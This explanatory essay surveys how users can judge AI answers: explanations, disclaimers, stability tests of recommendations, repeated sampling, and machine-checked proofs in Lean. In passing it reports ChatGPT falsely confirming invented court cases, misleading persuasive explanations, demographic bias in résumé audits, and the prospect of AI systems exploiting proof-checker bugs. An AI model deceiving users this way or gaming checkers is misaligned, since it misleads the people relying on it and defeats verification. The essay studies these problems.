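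A contradiction in an explanation is a useful warning, but the absence of one is only slightly reassuring. Suppose a program answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its explanations contain a contradiction for a quarter of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Checking for contradictions would catch 5 of the 20 wrong answers. Of the 95 answers that pass, 80 are right, so passing the check raises the probability that an answer is right only from 80% to 84%.

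In June 2026, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed this and other research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They conclude that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. People can exploit this by writing explanations meant to mislead. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that such explanations kept trust in wrong answers almost as high as trust in right ones.

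### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing answers

Companies can add a warning to a chatbot far more easily than they can supply good evidence for every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a disclaimer that stayed on the screen with two other simple changes, in an experiment with 400 people. One highlighted the words the model was least certain about. The other removed the direct answer, so people had to work it out from the rest of the response. Participants answered difficult questions, including logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

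The disclaimer did best, improving appropriate reliance on the LSAT questions without significantly increasing the time people needed. Highlighting uncertain words and removing the answer both reduced overreliance, but they took more time and did not improve appropriate reliance. They presumably made people warier of good answers as well as bad ones.

The disclaimer may have helped by prompting people to go back to the question and test the model's reasoning. They could do this because LSAT logic questions contain everything needed to solve them. Participants in the drone experiments couldn't look at the target again, which may be why the robot's warning did not prevent overreliance.

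Other results are less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its advice on diagnosis. In another study, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. A sceptical person still has to look for the error and recognise it.

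More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A reader warned that "this tool often misses items in long lists" can check for missing items, and can see which answers the warning applies to most. Like the pilots' knowledge that TCAS gives no commands near the ground, such a warning depends on someone having tested the tool.

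Participants' confidence was again a poor guide. In the experiment with the disclaimer, it generally rose more when they decided wrongly whether to rely on the model than when they decided correctly. Highlighting is also of limited use to people who don't know the subject, because they may see that the model was unsure of a term without knowing a better one. In the translation experiment at the start, highlights on Spanish words were the least useful aid for readers who didn't know Spanish.

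### The case against explanations

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw a more radical conclusion from results like these. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they argue that the attempt to win users' trust by explaining opaque models has failed. They criticize explanations produced after the fact, often by a second, simpler model that approximates the first. They say this approach contains a paradox. If the simpler model described the original completely and accurately, the original would no longer be opaque and would need no explaining. If it doesn't, users get an account that is wrong or incomplete in ways they can't see.

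Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review of 34 systems that generated explanations, most of which gave only shallow explanations. They would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify its performance. Users could then rely on the system without understanding it, much as pilots already rely on TCAS.

The experiments above support part of this argument. Explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues, and AI-written justifications did the same in the study by Irons and colleagues. If designers had to choose between a persuasive account of the AI's reasoning and no account, leaving it out would often be safer.

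A passage from a document is a different kind of explanation. It gives the reader evidence about the answer and makes no claim about what happened inside the AI, so the paradox doesn't apply to it. The dispute is partly about words, since Afroogh and colleagues criticize only accounts of how opaque models work. They agree with Fok and Weld that verification matters, but Afroogh and colleagues have experts test the system in advance, while Fok and Weld want users to be able to check the result they get.

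Expert testing can establish how often a tool is right on a certain kind of document, but not whether a particular answer is right. A user can find that out by checking the answer, but Fok and Weld acknowledge that most tasks don't allow an easy check. No passage can confirm a future outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a prisoner will reoffend, so for those decisions a user has little besides the system's record.

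Accurate accounts of a model's reasoning can still help developers find faults, as with the breathing artefact on the heart trace. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that inaccurate accounts may hide faults and give users unjustified confidence. Accuracy matters most when deciding whether to keep using a system. When a single answer comes with good evidence, the reader can judge the evidence instead.

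### What a reader new to the field can use

For someone who knows nothing about a field, solving the task alone is usually out of the question, so almost any check would be cheaper. The difficulty is being able to make the check at all. Fok and Weld take a condition from research on how groups solve problems: members who can't find the solution themselves must know enough to recognise it when somebody shows it to them. The aids differ a great deal in how much they require:

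| Aid | What the reader does | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in plain language | Compares it with the answer | The language it is written in |
| Passage in technical language | Compares it with the answer | What the terms and figures mean |
| Link to a source | Finds the relevant passage and compares it | The same, and whether the source is reliable |
| Contradiction in an explanation | Looks for statements that can't all be true | Often little about the field |
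| Written reasons for the answer | Judges whether they are true and sufficient | Usually the field itself |
| Highlighted words or a heat map | Judges whether those parts should matter | Usually the field itself |
| Confidence score | Compares it with the certainty required | How reliable such scores have been |

The first two rows may look the same on the screen. Suppose an AI says a new drug reduced deaths in a trial and quotes the result "hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.01". A layperson sees a number below 1 and may accept the answer. A statistician sees that the interval includes 1, so the trial can't rule out that the drug had no effect. The evidence is complete, but only the statistician can use it to check the answer. Irons and colleagues chose articles written for the public, so their good results with passages may not carry over to specialist documents.

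Written reasons have the same problem, though it is less obvious. "The price is fair for a car with this mileage" is easy to understand, but judging it requires knowledge of car prices. A reason is more useful if it refers to something the reader can observe. If the AI says the price is fair because the car has had one owner, the buyer can check the number of owners in the registration papers, but still has to take the AI's word that having one owner makes the price fair. At the extreme, a certificate lets the reader check the result without having to trust the program that produced it at all.

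A passage also lets a reader check only that an answer matches the document, not that the document is correct. That is enough for someone who needs to know what a contract says. Someone who wants to know whether a treatment works also needs evidence that the report is reliable, and a novice has to rely on Goldman's evidence about experts for that, such as the author's record and interests.

A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still check a quotation by searching the original document for the quoted words and reading the sentences on either side. This takes a few seconds and can reveal an invented quotation or one that leaves out an important "not". If the words aren't in the document in any form, the reader can reject the quotation as evidence.

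## Recommendations with no known right answer: testing whether the advice holds

Many questions have no document that a reader can search for the answer. Suppose the new manager of a small hotel asks a language model whether to include breakfast in the room price or sell it separately. No reference book has the answer for that particular hotel. Experience may not provide it either, because the manager will see the results of only one policy. If bookings rise after the manager includes breakfast in the price, they might have risen anyway.

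Without a known right answer, testers can't count how often such recommendations are right, so the manager has no track record to go by. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, instead propose testing whether the model gives the same recommendation when the question or the situation changes a little.

### Four degrees of support

Vardi and Sedoc call the strength of a recommendation its *epistemic warrant*, by which they mean the range of situations in which the recommendation holds. They take this idea from philosophers who judge how secure a belief is by asking whether it would still be true if circumstances were slightly different. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used "warrant" differently, for what a true belief needs to count as knowledge.

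The starting point is the situation that the user asked about, here a small hotel. A *refinement* is a narrower case within it, such as a small hotel near an airport. An *extension* goes beyond it, either to a broader situation (any hotel) or to a related one that overlaps with it (airport hotels of any size). Whether the recommendation holds in each of these determines its category:

| Category | Situation asked about | Reasonable refinements | Reasonable extensions |
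|---|---|---|---|
| No warrant | Fails | | |
| Conditional | Holds | Fails in at least one | |
| Basic | Holds | Holds in all | Fails in at least one |
| Strong | Holds | Holds in all | Holds in all |

A conditional recommendation may be good advice for most small hotels, but the manager has to find out whether this hotel is an exception. If the question described the hotel correctly, strong warrant gives the manager no more support than basic warrant. Strong warrant matters when the manager wants to apply the same advice elsewhere.

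### Four tests and one rule

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from a model's behaviour. They call the result a *reliance certificate*, although it reports how stable a recommendation is and does not prove it right, as a certificate in the stricter sense would. The tester first asks the model to choose between the two options, with the randomness in its answers turned down as far as possible. Four tests follow:

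1. *T0: ask again.* The tester puts the same question to the model ten more times, with the randomness turned up.
2. *T1: change the wording but not the decision.* The tester reverses the order of the options, asks which is worse instead of which is better, does both at once, and replaces a word with a close synonym. There are 4.2 of these variations per question on average.
3. *T2: add detail.* The tester asks about eight narrower situations.
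4. *T3: move to other situations.* The tester asks about eight broader or related ones.

Together with the original question, that makes about 31 questions. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the variations for T1, T2 and T3.

A recommendation fails a test if it reverses even once. If it fails T0 or T1, it has no warrant, regardless of the later tests. If it passes both but fails T2, it is conditional. If it fails only T3, it is basic, and if it never reverses, it is strong.

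The hotel's results might look like this. The hotel and all the answers are invented, and the table shows only some of the variations:

| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Is it better for a small hotel to include breakfast or sell it separately? | Include |
| T0 | The same question, ten times | Include, every time |
| T1 | The options in reverse order | Include |
| T1 | Which is *worse* for a small hotel? | Sell separately |
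| T1 | "Little" instead of "small" | Include |
| T2 | A small hotel for families | Include |
| T2 | A small hotel on a street full of cafés | Sell separately |
| T3 | Any hotel | Include |
| T3 | Any holiday accommodation | Sell separately |

The recommendation to include breakfast passes T0. It also passes T1, because the model names selling breakfast separately as the worse option, which is consistent with its recommendation. The answer reverses when the street is full of cafés, so the recommendation is conditional. It also reverses for holiday accommodation, but that doesn't change the category. If the answer had not reversed for the cafés, the category would have been basic.

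Knowing what would reverse the advice is more useful to the manager than knowing its category. Someone new to the hotel trade can't judge general advice about breakfast but can see whether there are cafés on the street.

However, the advice about cafés also has no known right answer, and it is less well tested than the original recommendation because the tester asks each T2 question only once. A careful manager would put the café question through T0 and T1 before acting on the advice.

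### Older ways to test without the answer

T1 builds on a method from software engineering. Programmers often can't check a program's output, for example when it reports the shortest route through a large network. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running such a program again on related questions and comparing the answers. If every road can be used in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the reported route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the distance from A to B.

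A program that breaks either rule has a fault, but one that obeys both may still be wrong. For example, a program that doubled every distance would pass both checks. Similarly, a model that fails T1 by rating the same option both better and worse is inconsistent, but a model that passes may still produce bad advice. T2 and T3 are different because the same policy need not suit every hotel. A reversal in either test shows a limit of the recommendation, not necessarily a fault in the model.

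T0 comes from research on *repeated sampling*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers the same question twice may reason differently each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models work through each problem 40 times and took the most common answer, a method they called *self-consistency*. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model's usual answer for the distance between the stops was 40 miles, but repeated attempts also produced the right answer, 25. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Answers were also more likely to be right when more of the attempts agreed on them.

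A more recent test suggests that this agreement can reveal errors that users can't see. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an Apple language model that runs on the user's device. A program given only what users can see in an answer barely distinguished the model's confident errors from its right answers, scoring 0.55 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing five answers to the same question worked better than any of the signals that take less computation. On factual questions, it scored 0.194 higher than a combined measure of the model's confidence.

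Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing repeated answers works because different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. In a choice between two options, all the mistakes lead to the same answer. If a model picks the worse option 90% of the time, five independent answers will all agree on it 59% of the time. Success with mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that repeated answers will expose bad advice on everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast.

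### What the validation measured

Vardi and Sedoc checked whether their results followed the patterns that should appear if the tests measure warrant. They couldn't check their categories against a recommendation's true warrant because it can't be observed.

Vardi and Sedoc first had eighteen people compare 24 of the variations with the original questions and judge whether each was narrower, broader, about equally broad, or related in some other way. The majority judgement matched the intended relationship for 23 of the 24. Of the individual judgements, 98% matched for T2, but only 79% for T1 and 72% for T3. Participants judged only how the situations were related, so their agreement doesn't show that the variations were reasonable for a decision-maker to consider.

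The next test used 40 questions that experts had graded beforehand, in ten sets of four, with one question for each category. Experts in fields such as hiring and hospitality wrote half the sets and reviewed the other half. For five of the six models tested, the categories rose significantly in the expected order. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the expected category exactly for 60% of the questions. GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker model, matched it for 30%, hardly better than the 25% it would have scored by failing T0 or T1 every time. It failed one of them on 36 of the 40 questions.

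The experts had named a preferred option for each of the 30 questions that they expected to have some warrant. Whenever a model's recommendation on one of these questions passed both T0 and T1, it matched the experts' choice. That is encouraging, but passing would be little extra evidence that the advice was right if recommendations that failed T0 or T1 matched the experts almost as often.

The largest test used 100 questions on 22 topics taken from real chatbot conversations, such as whether a motorcycle or a train is safer. Here Vardi and Sedoc compared the categories with how far people agreed among themselves. If n₁ people choose one option and n₂ choose the other, consensus is

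c = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂),

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. Each question received 20 to 22 answers from people who had not seen what the models recommended.

They chose consensus because people fill in missing details differently. Asked whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, someone who knows an engineering student may think of engineering students, while someone with a child in high school may think of younger pupils. If the best choice depends on such details, people will disagree, but a recommendation that holds in all these situations should attract more agreement.

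The categories correlated positively with consensus for all seven models, and the correlation was statistically significant for six. For those six, the rank correlations ranged from 0.369 to 0.585, so the categories accounted for about 14% to 34% of the variation in ranks. The relationship remained after adjusting for how long people took to answer, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain it.

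Consensus can't show that a recommendation is right. The formula doesn't include which option people preferred, so a model that consistently recommended the option everyone else rejected would still strengthen the correlation. People can also disagree about a question that has a clear answer. When 22 people were asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, they split 14 to 8. On that question, the recommendations of five of the seven models reached basic warrant, and the human disagreement seems a poor reason to doubt them.

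The results also depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed T0 or T1 on 25 of the 100 questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 81. The seven models' recommendations fell into all four categories when the question was whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's cost. Some of that variation may arise because the models recommended different options. But Vardi and Sedoc define warrant as a property of the recommendation, so when models recommend the same option but are placed in different categories, at least one category must be wrong.

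### Stability and stated confidence

A model can also report its confidence, but users often have no record to help them interpret the figure. Vardi and Sedoc asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 right after its recommendation. Recommendations with higher stated confidence tended to be in higher categories, with correlations from 0.219 to 0.641, but there were striking exceptions.

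One question was whether a musician is better off selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B both reported 100% confidence, but their recommendations reversed in T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its recommendation passed every test.

The categories predicted human consensus better than confidence alone for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the category to stated confidence raised the variation in consensus explained only from about 20% to 23%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. With the strongest models, the four tests may not reveal much more about consensus than a confidence figure does, and they take about thirty extra questions instead of one.

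For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of reversals was measurably related to human consensus in T1 but not in T0. So instead of repeating the question, a manager with one minute to spare would do better to swap the options or ask which one is worse. Each version should go into a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answer.

### Advice that is steadily wrong

A model can pass all four tests because the recommendation holds everywhere, or because the details don't affect the model's answer. For example, a model that tells every hotel to include breakfast will never reverse that advice. Vardi and Sedoc call such models "stubborn" and suggest that organisations first try a model on varied questions to see whether it puts nearly everything in the same category. This would catch a model that is stubborn on every question, but not one that is stubborn only about whether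 to include breakfast.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each factual question 15 extra times and separated steady errors, which the models repeated every time, from errors that varied. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but steady errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. A method that compares repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting steady ones, where 0.5 is guessing. These models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, asking again will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

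Consistency across related questions may be no better a guide. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts from one question to another. Among models with similar scores on medical tests, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model was vulnerable to mistakes about that concept. The manager needs this second comparison, because the choice is which of one model's recommendations to accept. However, medical concepts are very different from hotel pricing, and the paper measured consistency differently from Vardi and Sedoc.

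In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training. If a model has learned an error consistently, every answer will repeat it, and an AI that checks an AI's answers has no outside truth to compare them with. They propose recording a model's reasoning in a form that people can inspect and endorse.

A second model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Asking a model from a different company is therefore a much better way to check facts than asking the same model again.

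The second opinion may be less independent on business strategy. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers asked seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to support them. Across 15,000 simulations, the models usually favoured the same fashionable strategy, and they often stuck to it when the researchers reworded the question.

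Such advice could pass T0 and T1, and perhaps T2. The model would be recommending the fashionable option because of its training data rather than the firm's circumstances, though the option may still be right. Human consensus would be a poor safeguard, since many people have read the same management advice.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The categories depend on "reasonable" refinements and extensions. Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined, noting that philosophers do the same with ideas such as "nearby" possibilities. But a tester cannot leave the boundary vague and has to decide, for example, whether a hotel on a street full of cafés counts as reasonable.

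In practice, Claude Haiku chose the variations. It was instructed to replace a term with a more specific or more general one, and the researchers used every T2 and T3 variation it wrote. One advantage is that nobody could discard an awkward variation after seeing the answer, since Vardi and Sedoc insist that a variation's reasonableness must not depend on the result. But an absurd variation can lower the category, and the category can be raised if a variation is missing. For example, if Claude Haiku lacks the information that a hotel needs a kitchen licence to serve cooked food, no variation will mention it.

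The researchers repeated the work with GPT-5.4 mini as the writer and with different instructions. The link with consensus remained significant for all six models, but it was weaker than before for the five they tested both times. Claude Haiku's correlation fell from 0.557 to 0.384. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend on a single writer, though its strength depends on how the variations are produced. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that experts or the managers themselves could add variations for the decision at hand.

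The number of variations also affects the result. Because one reversal is enough to fail, a tester who writes 80 refinements will probably find more exceptions than one who writes eight. T0 has a similar weakness. A model that reverses its recommendation 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten repetitions. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, ten repetitions without a reversal are still consistent with a reversal rate as high as about 26%. Vardi and Sedoc keep the number of reversals alongside the category, and a user should look at both, because one reversal in ten and nine in ten both mean "no warrant".

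### From a category to a decision

The acceptance rule requires a probability that the recommendation is right, and none of the four categories provides one. Nobody knows what share of strong recommendations are right, or how often wrong ones pass all four tests, so the manager can't calculate the value of the tests the way the worked example at the start did for a poor check. Vardi and Sedoc accept that a category is only one input. The same result might justify a cheap change that the manager can undo, but not an expensive one.

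"No warrant" is also ambiguous, because reversals that look the same can have different causes. Two options may be so close that a sensible adviser would waver between them, in which case choosing the wrong one does little harm. Or the model's answer may change because it lacks information about an important difference. The manager should pick the cheaper option in the first case and look for another adviser in the second.

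No study has yet shown that people decide better with a reliance certificate. Some evidence suggests they might merely accept more of the stable advice. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), a model's consistency changed how much people relied on it but not how accurate they were. In a study by Kim and colleagues, some ChatGPT users said that seeing the same answer several times had made them more confident.

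The effect on decisions is hard to test because researchers can't measure appropriate reliance without knowing which recommendations are right. Vardi and Sedoc suggest using decisions that researchers can eventually judge by an independent standard. For example, an experiment could use past business choices where a company had tried both options, and hide the outcomes from the participants.

### What this user can inspect and contest

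For Vardi and Sedoc, a recommendation has the same warrant whoever reads it. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (August 2026), Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt instead propose asking whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, check it, contest it or reject it. By their standard, an experienced hotelier might be justified in relying on an answer while the new manager is not.

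Karnatak and colleagues set three conditions, all of them necessary:

- *Epistemic humility.* The system makes clear where its competence ends and what the user should do about it. It continues to do so when the user presses for confirmation.
- *Epistemic access.* The user can inspect the evidence for a claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge or correct the output.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice.* The system takes the knowledge of users and affected people seriously, whatever their identity or professional status.

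Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing another. A system that admits its uncertainty but gives users no way to challenge it would still fail.

Their example of a humility failure also shows the limits of asking again. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it had said they were. The lawyers needed to check a source outside the conversation, such as a legal database.

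The third condition suggests changing who is asking or whom the question is about, a variation that Vardi and Sedoc's T1 leaves out. Karnatak and colleagues describe an audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which only the names on résumés changed. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the comparisons by race. In another study they cite, models gave more complete medical guidance on the same case when the question appeared to come from a physician rather than a patient. The hotel manager could ask once as a newcomer and once as the owner of ten hotels. If the recommendation for the same hotel changes, the model is responding to the person rather than the decision.

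A bare label such as "strong warrant" would give the manager hardly any access. The full list of questions and answers would give more, because the manager could see that the answer reverses for the café street and could add a question about a hotel without a cook. But the list shows only when the answer changes, so a recommendation with strong warrant could still fail the access condition if the model gave no evidence for it.

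The access condition may also be too demanding for users who know nothing about the subject. The new manager can object to the advice but has little basis for doing so, and if the model gives way to every objection, its giving way is no evidence about whether the advice was sound. Airline pilots can't contest a TCAS command, but the system's testing justifies obeying it. Comparable tests of generative AI, where they exist, could likewise justify relying on an answer that the user can't examine.

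The framework also sets requirements but doesn't provide a measurement. Karnatak and colleagues don't specify how much uncertainty a system must communicate or how easy it must be to challenge, and they let these thresholds vary with the setting. Like the reliance certificate, their proposal has not been tested to see whether systems that meet its conditions lead to better decisions.

AVA-AI, a system that answers policy questions from World Bank reports, at first had only about 50 reports and declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time. Users took the refusals as a sign that it wasn't very capable. Once it had more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to treat a refusal as information about the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations had no warrant in a quarter of Vardi and Sedoc's questions, and a manager who sees the no-warrant label that often may start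 to ignore it.

Karnatak and colleagues recommend *calibrated friction*, which means slowing users down in proportion to the risk of relying on an answer and directing them to something worth checking. The T2 reversals could provide things to check. For example, a program could prompt the hotel manager to say whether there are cafés nearby before it shows any recommendation.

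## Machine-checked proofs: results that anyone can confirm

The hotel manager could test whether a recommendation was stable, but not whether it was right. Some programs produce a certificate with each answer, which people can use to confirm the answer even if they had no idea what to expect. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) describe many such programs in *Certifying Algorithms* and argue that only this kind is satisfactory for complicated tasks, because the user of an ordinary program can't tell whether a bug has made the answer wrong.

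### A certificate that fits on one line

Suppose a program gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. Few people would know whether that looks right. But the program also prints this line:

21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071

The user first confirms that 21 divides both numbers by checking that 1071 is 21 × 51 and 462 is 21 × 22. The user then uses the line to rule out a larger common divisor. A number that divides both 462 and 1071 also divides 7 × 462 and 3 × 1071, so it must also divide their difference, 3234 − 3213 = 21. No number above 21 divides 21, so 21 is the greatest common divisor.

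Wrong answers fail this check. If the program gave 42, the user would find that it doesn't divide 1071. If it gave 7, which does divide both numbers, the program could not produce a matching line, because every combination of this kind is a multiple of 21. An answer that passes is therefore certain to be right, even if the program is wrong 99 times in 100, as long as the user does the arithmetic correctly.

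Certificates can also support the answer "no". Suppose an organiser wants to seat guests at two tables and keep apart every pair who have quarrelled. If a seating plan exists, the program can print it. When none exists, there is always a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next, and the program can print that instead. The ring rules out any plan because its guests would have to alternate between the tables, and with an odd number the last would share a table with the first, with whom they have also quarrelled.

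### A bound for a delivery route

A planner can measure a delivery route, but neither its length nor the improving results in a MAP-Elites archive show whether a shorter one exists. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that finding the shortest route is one of tens of thousands of equivalent problems. Either all of them have a fast method or none does, and nobody has found one. A program can still prove that no route is shorter than a certain length.

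Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits four customers and returns after 105 kilometres. The program also assigns a number to each stop: 12 to the depot, 8 to customer A, 10 to B, 9 to C and 11 to D. It has chosen them so that the distance between any two stops is at least the sum of their numbers:

| Leg of the route | Distance (km) | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to A | 21 | 20 |
| A to B | 19 | 18 |
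| B to C | 20 | 19 |
| C to D | 22 | 20 |
| D to depot | 23 | 23 |
| Total | 105 | 100 |

Every round trip arrives at each stop once and leaves it once, so the sums for its legs include each number twice. The five numbers add up to 50, so no round trip can be shorter than 100 kilometres. The proposed route is therefore at most 5% longer than the shortest possible route, and may be the shortest. The user can confirm this by comparing ten distances with ten sums, which requires no experience of logistics.

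The newcomer who had to approve a delivery plan at once could act on such a bound, because searching further would save at most 5 kilometres. But the bound depends on the distances in the program's map and doesn't help if a road is closed.

### From the four-colour theorem to Lean

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but some proofs are too long for people to check. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer check each one, which took about 1,200 hours. Many mathematicians were uneasy because nobody could check the computer's part by hand.

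The part Appel and Haken did by hand also contained errors, which they later corrected. In the 1990s, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up and wrote a shorter one, which still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier then turned the shorter proof into a *formal* one, with every step spelled out for a program called Coq to check. He finished in 2005, almost thirty years after the original proof.

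Mathematicians now often use a similar program called Lean. A theorem in Lean has a *statement*, which is the exact claim, and a *proof*, which derives it from a few basic assumptions. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows the rules of logic. For the greatest common divisor, the kernel would check the arithmetic and the step from "d divides 462 and 1071" to "d divides 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071".

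*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small component that users have to trust. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. An AI could make thousands of failed attempts, and the kernel would reject them all until one worked. Because a kernel may contain a bug, Lean's developers strongly recommend checking important proofs with several kernels written by different people.

### When the checker is wrong

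In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof that the Collatz conjecture is wrong. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar produced the false proof with the help of AI, and it exploited a bug in the kernel. A separately written checker, nanoda, accepted it too.

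Kumar's false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker, nanoda. Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on rival proof checkers, considers this a blow to the idea of independent certificates. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that the first had missed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, replies in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and the proof passed only a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel an hour after they received the bug report.

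Two checkers give less protection against deliberate attacks than against accidents. If each accepted one false proof in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But a proof built to exploit a bug in each checker would pass both every time. This would be a serious problem if AI systems looked for such bugs when they couldn't find a real proof, but Breitner has not seen one do this without being told to.

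Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the program and the proof. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause errors, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language. Users still have to trust something, but an error would now have to get past several quite different programs.

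### Two proofs in four hours

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a larger table, the permanent adds up all the products that take one number from each row and each column, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products.

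The minus signs make an enormous difference. They allow a shortcut that computes the determinant quickly, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n table grows faster than any fixed power of n. Lance Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound, which for large tables is

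2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)),

where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. A fixed power n^k equals 2^(k × log n). The exponent in Anthropic's bound is c × (log n)^(1/3) times log n, so the bound overtakes n^k once c × (log n)^(1/3) is greater than k. This happens for every k if n is large enough. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the corresponding power in OpenAI's proof as 5/4 instead of 4/3, which leads to a slightly weaker bound but the same conclusion. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the exact difficulty of the permanent is still unknown.

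新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP≠VNP, the algebraic version of P≠NP, appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes apart. Anthropic's 70-page paper has no human author and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof has 440,000 lines. No mathematician had gone through the whole of Anthropic's proof by hand when it came out, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). Even so, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson considers both proofs certified well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

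Most experts had expected VP ≠ VNP to be true, but this didn't help them judge the proofs, because a faulty proof would have reached the same conclusion. A certificate also lets people accept a result that goes against their expectations. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture about the difficulty of computation, which many experts had believed. Aaronson then lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP, a more famous conjecture, from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

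Having two proofs helps mainly to show that the companies stated the theorem correctly in Lean, because a mistake in one company's definitions would probably not appear in the other's. It adds little evidence that each proof is valid, since the kernel has already checked both. The two proofs are not entirely independent, since Aaronson finds their methods similar and both companies started from the same literature.

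### Whether the theorem is the right one

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the example doesn't exclude it, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean still accepts this as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it.

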